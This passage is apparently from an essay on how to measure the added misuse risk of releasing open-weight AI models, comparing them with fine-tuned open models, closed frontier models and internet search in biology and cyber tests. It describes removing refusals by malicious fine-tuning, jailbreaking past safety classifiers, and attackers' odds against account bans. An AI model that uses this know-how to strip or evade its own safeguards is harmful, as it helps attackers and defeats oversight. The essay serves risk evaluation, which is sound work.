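| 46 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 46 | 4 | 10 | −6 |

If the reported gap is zero, equal treatment could only have moved the result in the comparator's favour. Unequal treatment thus makes a finding of "no uplift" stronger. The near ties on Gryphon Free Response and Tacit Knowledge are of this kind. (A tie in total scores can still hide some uplift if the two models get different questions right.)

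A reported gap of 4 points is much harder to interpret. It could be a real lead, or it could come entirely from training that the comparator never had. SecureBio's gap of 3 to 5 points has this problem, and so does the lead on TroubleshootingBench, although gpt-oss was also ahead there without malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's results give some idea of how large the missing gain might be. Most of the biology model's improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. Jailbreaks had already removed many of the comparators' refusals, but the main comparators had no browser on OpenAI's own tests, so the missing gain there could be substantial. On SecureBio's tests R1 had a browser, which makes that comparison fairer, but it hadn't been trained to use it. The original gpt-oss had been trained to browse before its release, and OpenAI then trained it further. It seems quite possible that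 similar training would have gained R1 the few points needed to close the gap, but nobody ran that experiment.

### When the testers also miss something in the new model

The reassuring reading of a zero gap assumes that the testers got nearly everything out of the new model. If they did not, a second error pulls the other way. With the true gap now meaning the difference between the two models at their best:

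reported gap = true gap + gain missed in the comparator − gain missed in the new model

A finding of "no uplift" is reliable only if the testers underestimated the comparator's capabilities by at least as much as the new model's. That is probably true of the gpt-oss study, since the comparators had no fine-tuning.

This isn't certain, though. OpenAI says a real attacker might do better by collecting more varied training data, building software that splits a task among several copies of the model, or training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers tried some less demanding additions. Having many copies vote on biology questions did not raise the score. In cybersecurity, training on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting the model choose among several possible next steps added no more than four points.

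They also looked for signs that filtering the biology data had weakened gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by quickly putting the missing data back. The evidence is indirect because the two models differ in other ways.

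A developer can produce the opposite bias without falsifying any scores, for example by fine-tuning its own model for an afternoon and comparing it with a public model that hobbyists have spent months improving. It has then missed a larger gain in its own model than in the public one, so a tie is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve after release. Developers who want to publish have a reason to make this mistake, so a report should state how much effort went into each model.

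### What equal treatment would cost

OpenAI says that it did not have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. At an assumed seven-figure budget for each, fine-tuning three comparison models would add between $3 million and $30 million. OpenAI reports that the main training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Fine-tuning every comparison model could therefore cost more than the computing for the model under test. It would also take engineers' time, because a training method that works well on one company's model usually needs adjusting for another's.

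Testers can avoid much of this by working in stages. They first compare the fine-tuned new model with existing models whose refusals they have bypassed. On tests where the new model doesn't lead, they can stop if they fine-tuned it seriously. On tests where it does lead, they fine-tune the closest comparator, starting with refusals and browsing because those produced most of the gain for gpt-oss, and then run the test again. OpenAI would have had to retrain one or two models to settle the results on TroubleshootingBench and SecureBio's tests. This method can still miss a comparator that starts further behind but improves more with training, so it is worth including a runner-up if the budget allows.

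Another option is to give every model, including the new one, the same modest amount of fine-tuning. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores no longer reflect the worst case, so a developer would still need one serious fine-tuning attempt on its own model to judge absolute risk.

### Practice on public tests, hardware and made-up answers

Even with equal fine-tuning, a model's score may not reflect how useful it is to an attacker. One cause is training on many questions that resemble a public benchmark, which can raise the score by more than it raises the underlying ability. Malicious fine-tuning can have the same effect. OpenAI included one section of LAB-Bench in its biology training, and ProtocolQA comes from another, so some of the slight lead over R1 on ProtocolQA may reflect familiarity with the style of question. The competing models may also have trained heavily on public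 tests, so it's hard to know which side benefits.

New or private questions reduce the problem. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that were not available online, then introduced errors. OpenAI added the test after outside reviewers commented on its method. Three of SecureBio's four tests are also not public, according to its *2025 in Review*. gpt-oss had its clearest lead on TroubleshootingBench, and practice on public questions is unlikely to explain that lead. However, the test has only 52 questions, and OpenAI designed it.

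Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to run. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and wouldn't fit on that GPU even with the same compression. For someone who owns one such GPU and wants to work in private, a model that only ties with R1 could be a large improvement. The right baseline for this person is the best earlier model that runs on the same machine, a comparison OpenAI's study doesn't include. Someone willing to use a hosted copy of R1 gains less, although the hosting company can then see the requests and block the account.

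Smaller models are also generally cheaper to fine-tune. OpenAI says its scores leave out how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, among other factors. Testers could account for this by reporting the best existing open model at each of several hardware limits, such as one processor, eight processors and no limit, and comparing the new model with each.

The third difference is how often a model makes things up. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b about four thousand short factual questions without a browser. It answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, leaving only 5% unanswered. On questions about people, 49.1% of its answers were wrong, compared with 36.1% for o4-mini. OpenAI's table has no figures for R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and the questions aren't about biology, so these results can't be used to correct the comparison.

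An accuracy score doesn't distinguish made-up answers from admissions of ignorance. Of two models that each get 60% of a test right, one might answer "I don't know" to the rest while the other invents answers. An experienced biologist would catch many of the inventions, but a novice might spend weeks on an experiment that could never work, so the second model is less useful to novices than its score suggests. Browsing tends to reduce made-up answers, which is another reason to give every model the same tools. Counting wrong answers separately from refusals and admissions of ignorance takes testers almost no extra work.

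### Inkling and the test of material risk

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and audio, on July 15, 2026, and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that neither model was among the most capable, so it based the release mainly on whether they would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open models. It concluded that this was unlikely.

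The company used internal tests, four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study. One of those organisations, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests on them in the same domains. It reports that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

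| | gpt-oss (2025) | Inkling (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed by training | Yes | Yes |
| Further training in the dangerous domain | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | None described |
| Open comparators on dangerous-capability tests | Three main models, named (biology only) | Not named |
| Scores on those tests | Published | Not published |
| Fine-tuning of the comparators | None | Not stated |

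The company calls its fine-tuning a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only training the model to comply, so the study tests the helpful-only model. Leaving out training on specialist material may not matter much in biology, because most of the gain for gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from browsing. But Inkling is a different and newer model, and an attacker who trained it on such material might make it more capable.

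Thinking Machines also calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient". It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible because the best available score doesn't measure how many people can achieve it.

Thinking Machines argues that its models don't meaningfully broaden access because people can already download models that are at least as strong in these domains. This argument is incomplete, because who can use a model also depends on the hardware it needs. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, which means eight Nvidia H200s or four of the newer B300s. The compressed version of Inkling-Small needs at least 180 GB and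 can run on a single B300, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Yet Inkling-Small scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 77.6% for Inkling.

The company had better evidence available. In the same card, MiniMax M2.7, an open model with 230 billion parameters to Inkling-Small's 276 billion, scores 79.9% on the same test. For coding, at least, people could already download a slightly smaller model that was about as good. The same comparison is missing for hacking and biology.

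The numbers that the company did publish cover other things, and those on general ability support the claim that Inkling was behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2 beats Inkling on every reasoning, coding and agent test in the model card for which both have a score. On the agent test Terminal Bench, GLM-5.2 scores 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%.

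But the ranking depends on the subject. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Thinking Machines reports scores of 43.9% for Inkling, 38.1% for GLM-5.2 and 57.0% for another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. If recall matters more in biology than skill with a terminal, DeepSeek V4 Pro may be the better model to compare against in biology. Thinking Machines doubts that dangerous abilities always rise with general intelligence, particularly in biology, where a model may need to have read specific documents. If so, general benchmarks can't replace the scores it left out.

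The model cards also include safety scores, which mostly measure refusals. On FORTRESS, a set of adversarial harmful requests, Thinking Machines reports 78.0% for Inkling, compared with 77.6% for the next-best open model in the table and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a good result for ordinary users of the released model, but, as the company acknowledges, it has little bearing on an attacker who fine-tunes the weights.

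The conclusion about Inkling may well be right. Inkling trails GLM-5.2 on most general tests, so it would need some unusual strength to lead all open models in a dangerous domain, and FAR.AI's testers had a chance to find one. But outsiders can't check the central comparison, because they don't know which models Inkling was comparable to, how close the scores were, or how large a difference the company would have called material. The company could have provided most of this information by reporting the helpful-only versions' total scores beside those of two or three named open models, without publishing any dangerous questions.

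Moonshot AI published totals of this kind for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and a named open competitor, but the scores are for the models before any attacker has retrained them.

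## Comparing with closed frontier models

Developers also compare open models with closed frontier models, the most capable models that companies offer only through their own interfaces. A closed model can serve three purposes in such a comparison, and each calls for a different way of testing it. It can represent a tool that an attacker might misuse if the open model didn't exist. It can stand in for a capability threshold, if its developer has already decided whether it crosses that threshold. It can also provide a date from which testers can work out how many months open models are behind.

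| Purpose | How to test the closed model | What a lower score for the open model supports |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's alternative | As the public gets it, with testers trying to get past its safeguards | Attackers could already get at least as much help elsewhere |
| A stand-in for a threshold | With refusals removed | The open model is below the threshold, if the closed one is |
| A marker of the lag | With refusals removed, noting the release date | Defenders have had some time to prepare |

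### gpt-oss against o3

In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI used one closed model, o3, both as the alternative an attacker could use and as a stand-in for its High threshold. For biology, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of o3, which doesn't refuse requests. It calls this version an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. For hacking, OpenAI used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

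| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | One point higher |
| OpenAI's other three biology tests | Lower |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About level |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both zero |

OpenAI writes in its abstract that the fine-tuned gpt-oss "underperforms" o3. That fairly describes the company's own tests taken together, but SecureBio's tests showed no clear difference. Where o3 was ahead, its lead is probably real, because OpenAI expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which had the malicious fine-tuning.

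OpenAI had rated o3 below High in biology. If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should also be below High, provided the tests measure the ability that the threshold describes. A helpful-only o3 is the right version for this argument because the threshold concerns what a model can do, which refusals would hide.

By then, however, o3 was no longer the most advanced model in biology. On July 17, 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had published the system card for ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. A model that trailed o3 was probably below High, but one that trailed ChatGPT Agent could still have been High. A developer who reported only that its model trailed the frontier would therefore not have shown whether the model reached the High threshold. In cybersecurity, it didn't matter which of the two closed models was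 the baseline, because OpenAI judged both to be well below High.

The tie on SecureBio's tests weakens the biology argument. If o3 was just below the threshold, a model that tied with it could be above, given the error in the scores. OpenAI describes existing models as "solidly below" High in cybersecurity but makes no such statement about biology. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them. On that view, an open model could cross its threshold while only matching a closed model that hasn't crossed its own.

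OpenAI could have strengthened the argument by scoring ChatGPT Agent on the same tests. With one closed model on each side of the threshold, readers could have seen which one gpt-oss was closer to.

### Does "weaker than closed models" mean little added risk?

Companies filter requests to their closed models, monitor accounts and ban users, and dealing with these measures takes an attacker time and money. People often assume unrestricted access when they argue that an open model adds little risk if closed models are already better.

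Helpful-only scores don't reflect the difficulty of getting past a closed model's safeguards, so they give an upper bound on what attackers can get from that model. Comparing an open release with that upper bound gives a lower bound on what the release adds, but a developer who wants to show that the release is safe needs an upper bound on what it adds. The helpful-only o3 was therefore a good stand-in for the threshold, but it overestimated what attackers could get from the closed model.

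SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates how generous such an estimate can be. SecureBio tested several versions of this closed OpenAI model, which came out in November 2026. In one test, the model had to evade DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies run on orders for custom DNA. The helpful-only version scored 69.8%, while the versions with full production safeguards refused every request. Using 69.8% as the baseline would credit attackers with help that the public service didn't give them when asked directly.

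The reply is that safeguards are imperfect, and the same tests support this. SecureBio notes that attackers could use jailbreaks to get past the classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers), and that the developer may switch the classifiers off for trusted users. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, so the model itself would rarely have refused such requests from anyone who got past the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

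Neither extreme is right, then. A closed model deserves some credit as an alternative, but less than its helpful-only score. The difference can be written as a discount:

discount = 1 − (score the attacker gets from the public service) ÷ (score with safeguards off)

Suppose a new open model scores 60 on a test, a closed model scores 75 with its safeguards off, and the best open model already available scores 40.

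| Discount | What the attacker gets from the closed model | Best alternative | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 75 (closed) | −15 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 (closed) | 0 |
| 40% | 45 | 45 (closed) | 15 |
| 60% | 30 | 40 (open) | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 (open) | 20 |

If the discount is below 20%, the new model is no better than what the attacker already has. Above about 47%, the existing open model is more useful to the attacker than the closed model, so it becomes the baseline and the new model's lead stays at 20. A tester may not need to know the exact discount if it is clearly below 20% or clearly above 47%.

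On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss was about level with o3, so even a small discount to o3's score to reflect what attackers could actually use would have put gpt-oss ahead. DeepSeek R1, an open model only 3 to 5 points behind, limited gpt-oss's lead. The comparison with o3 therefore provided almost no evidence that the release was safe on those tests. It provided more on OpenAI's own tests, where o3 was ahead, but how much depends on a discount that nobody measured.

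The number of attempts matters too. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt on a closed service, who loses the account after two attempts, succeeds 51% of the time, while one with only a 10% chance per attempt on an open model succeeds 88% of the time if they can make 20 attempts. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional hacking set. It thought a well-resourced group working offline, for instance searching open-source code for flaws, might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. On a closed service, the developer could also see the attempts.

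To measure the discount, testers would need to recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind. These participants would attempt the same tasks on the public service, with a fixed budget and with monitoring and bans switched on, and then on a helpful-only version. Testers would record how much participants completed on each version, how many accounts they lost and how long each account lasted. Developers could add data on how quickly they catch real abusers. The result would probably differ by domain and by attacker, since a novice may know no jailbreaks. The public o3's refusals would have hindered an attacker very little on hacking tasks in 2025, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's production versions gave no help with the screening-evasion requests.

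The discount can also change quickly. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. A developer can fix a jailbreak in a closed model in the same way after release, and an attacker who relied on it then loses that alternative to the open model. Nobody can fix an open model this way, so an open release that adds little to what attackers can do while the jailbreak works may add much more once the jailbreak is fixed.

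### How many months behind?

Defenders use the comparison to judge how long they have to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in July 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds closed models that perform about as well as an open one and counts the months between their release dates. The institute used two kinds of test. The first was 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. The second kind was cyber ranges, simulated networks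 that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of these, The Last Ones, is the 32-step corporate network that testers later used for Kimi K3. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This four-month lag held at all four difficulty levels, though the top level has only eight tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025.

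The estimate describes the best open model more than open models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even when released. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. The step count also doesn't show whether a model that stalls partway through a range lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

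AISI also compared prices. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range, limited to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro might get stuck at the same step every time, but on tasks where luck plays a part, the lag in months understates how useful a cheap model is.

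The institute says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also didn't maliciously fine-tune them. For an attacker who does both, the lag is likely to be shorter than the estimate, though it's hard to say by how much. OpenAI's cyber training barely improved gpt-oss, but Moonshot AI's additional training of K3 more than doubled the model's score on the company's exploit test. Few attackers could pay for training on that scale, yet the result shows that further training can make a model far more capable than tests of the released version suggest.

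Other estimates vary with the tests and the models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests and estimated that GLM-5.3, the index's leading open model, is 6 to 7 months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general capability and found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. A developer shouldn't use a general figure like that for a claim about hacking, and AISI warns against applying its own hacking figure to other domains.

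### Kimi K3 and the gap in points

A week after AISI published its estimate, its joint test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seemed to contradict it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working exploit. The Decoder reports exact scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 trailed those models by 44 points and GLM-5.2 by 52, though AISI had just estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind.

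The difference was even larger at the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 never reached it, so its 32.2% comes entirely from partial progress.

These comparisons have some limits. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which suits measuring ability but not judging what the public can get from them. K3's hosting set-up allowed only some of the tests. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed. Without names, readers can't look up release dates to convert the 44 points into months. An average also understates the best closed model.

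The months and the points don't actually conflict. They are related roughly as follows:

gap in points ≈ points the closed frontier gains per month × lag in months

The gap in points between open and closed models can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. If closed models gain 2 points a month and open models are 8 months behind, the gap is 16 points. If closed models speed up to 10 points a month and the lag falls to 5 months, the gap grows to 50 points. Something like this happened in 2026. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The ExploitBench average came from the most capable American models in July, after those jumps.

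Near the top of a test, a small gap in scores can represent months of progress. If closed models score 97% and open models 94%, the gap is only 3 points, but the closed models may have taken eight months to get from 94% to 97%.

For abilities that grow by doubling, a ratio is more informative than a difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling took half the time, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

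The lag also depends on what counts as catching up, and would be longer if that meant succeeding reliably rather than once. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and K3 completed it three months later. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, another set of long tasks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later, but the strongest closed models were still clearly better at sustaining a long operation.

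By the end of the year, K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 was released in June and K3.1 Pro in October, a lag of four months. An attacker who wanted a private copy would have had to wait five months, until K3.1 Pro's weights were published in November. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open models had become more capable. In July it had declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps they made in spring.

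AISI also calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level, so its release may have provided some marginal uplift for attacks that require many steps. The earlier comparison with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit test had suggested that the release added little.

Closed frontier models had meanwhile improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

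### Should scrutiny depend on distance from the frontier?

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, built this comparison into a policy in November 2026. In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend basing the level of scrutiny on how capable a release is relative to closed models.

| Position of the open model | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
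| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standard evaluation methods and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry |

Serious evaluation is expensive, and a developer whose model is years behind the closed frontier shouldn't have to pay for an outside audit. The size of the gap can also help in judging risk, since defenders may already have used a stronger closed model to fix the flaws that a weaker open one could exploit. This holds only if defenders had access to the closed model and used the time well, and it applies better to software, which companies can patch, than to biology.

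However, Tse and colleagues give no number for "well below", and the available measures lead to different conclusions. K3 seems to need only light scrutiny if judged by ExploitBench, where it was 44 points behind. But it was three months behind in completing The Last Ones for the first time, which makes it seem close to the frontier. A developer could choose whichever measure requires less work.

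The larger problem is that distance from the frontier doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50. At first, the best closed model scores 30 and a new open model scores 25. The open model gets substantial scrutiny because the gap is small, although it isn't dangerous. Two years later, the best closed model scores 95 and a new open model scores 60. This open model gets light scrutiny because it is 35 points behind, although it is well past the danger point. A company can even reduce the scrutiny that an unchanged open model gets by releasing a stronger closed model.

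By late 2026 the frontier was high enough that an open model could be well behind it and still have concerning capabilities. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers disabled, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test questions it answered, while the human expert baseline was 21.6%. An open model that scored 40% would be about 21 points behind the frontier but have nearly twice the experts' score. In hacking, the British and American testers concluded from K3's one success on The Last Ones that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also found K3 to be "significantly below" the frontier.

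Other parts of the framework should catch such a model. Tse and colleagues set absolute red lines, for example for cyberattacks and biological threats, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one, however far it is behind the frontier. They also say that worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning is necessary before an open release. But they don't explain how this fits with "simplified evaluation" for models well below the frontier. If simplified evaluation skips the fine-tuning, a developer could miss evidence that its model crosses a red line.

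Changing the order of the steps would remove most of the conflict. A developer would first fine-tune its model and test it against the red lines, then use distance from the frontier to decide how much further auditing and monitoring to do. K3 would have received the full test of what an attacker could turn its weights into, whether its gap to the frontier was measured as three months or 44 points.

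## Comparing with internet search

To compare two models, testers can give both the same questions and subtract one score from the other. That doesn't work with a search engine, which returns pages and leaves someone to find the right ones, judge them and act on them. A comparison with internet search therefore needs people. In a human uplift study, researchers usually divide participants at random into a control group that works with search alone and a treatment group that has search and the model:

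uplift = (success rate with search and the model) − (success rate with search alone)

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the reason.

### The first studies

A 2023 exercise shows why the control group is necessary. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes how 17 people were given one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They used two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 side by side. One was the ordinary chat version. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy that an outside developer had trained not to refuse requests, for about $200. The researchers then trained it further on virology papers for about $20. The ordinary version refused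 almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the necessary information, though one came very close.

The participants used both versions of the model and could also search the web, so the exercise compared a model with a modified copy of itself, which measures the safety gap. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to measure marginal risk against older technologies such as web search, but nobody in the exercise worked with web search alone, and a good searcher might have got just as far that way in three hours.

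Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already on the internet. They answered that models can be dangerous without revealing anything new, because they make it easier for non-experts to understand a complex subject and judge what is feasible. This is plausible, but testing how much easier models make this than search does requires a comparison group with only internet search, which the exercise lacked.

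Two studies published in early 2024 had such a group. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, the teams with models scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). The research institute RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The models refused some participants' requests, which would not have hindered an attacker with a fine-tuned open model.

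The other study was OpenAI's, of GPT-4. VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* describes its 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students with at least one university biology course. They answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

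Both studies scored written work, and a plan that looks convincing on paper can still fail in a laboratory.

### Design choices that move the result

The uplift a study reports depends partly on who participates. Trained people ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, which raises uplift, but they also need less help, which lowers it. In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more than the students, although neither gain was conclusive. A trial with novices may therefore understate how much a model would help a trained attacker.

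Participants also differ in how well they use chatbots. If they use them badly, the study will measure less uplift than a practised user would get. Researchers can reduce this problem with a few hours of training, but they should give it to both groups so that the treatment group doesn't get extra teaching as well as a model.

A small laboratory study shows how much the time limit can matter. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience in biology tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed the three-day procedure, and one of the five without it did. After a second attempt,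 the totals were four and three. The gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 20, so a study that allowed only one attempt would have reported twice the uplift.

(With such small groups, even the first gap means little. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.)

A study can miss uplift if its task is too easy or too hard. If the task is too easy, most of the control group succeeds and the model has little room to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues had this problem, partly because an expert helped participants who got stuck. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. But if hardly anyone can complete the task with AI either, researchers will again find no difference between the groups.

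The choice of what to score also matters. At Los Alamos, seven people finished the procedure, but chemical analysis found no proinsulin in two of their samples, one from each group. Scoring each intermediate step gives researchers more to compare than a single pass or fail, but it also makes it easier to find uplift that may not matter, since an attacker who completes nine of ten steps has no weapon. Scorers shouldn't know which group a result came from, because their expectations could affect their marks.

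Participants, however, always know whether they have a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how people without AI may work harder to prove they can do without it, which makes the uplift look smaller, or lose heart and try less, which makes it look larger. There is no placebo for a chatbot, so researchers can't remove either reaction completely.

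### The laboratory trial of 2025

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempt harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether they could complete three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

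Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The treatment group could then use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

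Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, this doesn't show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

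Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The treatment group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They pooled the tasks because so few people had finished, so this estimate deserves less weight than their planned analysis. It still makes a very large uplift from those models, used in that way, look unlikely.

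### The computer-based study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a team mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect on written and coding tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Ten participants from non-scientific fields alternated between working with and without language models. The researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, to a single condition.

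Across the tests, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The 4.16-times improvement given in the abstract is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47, alternating for 10 |
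| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Measure of success | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy on questions and computer tasks |
| Search alone | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Search and models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

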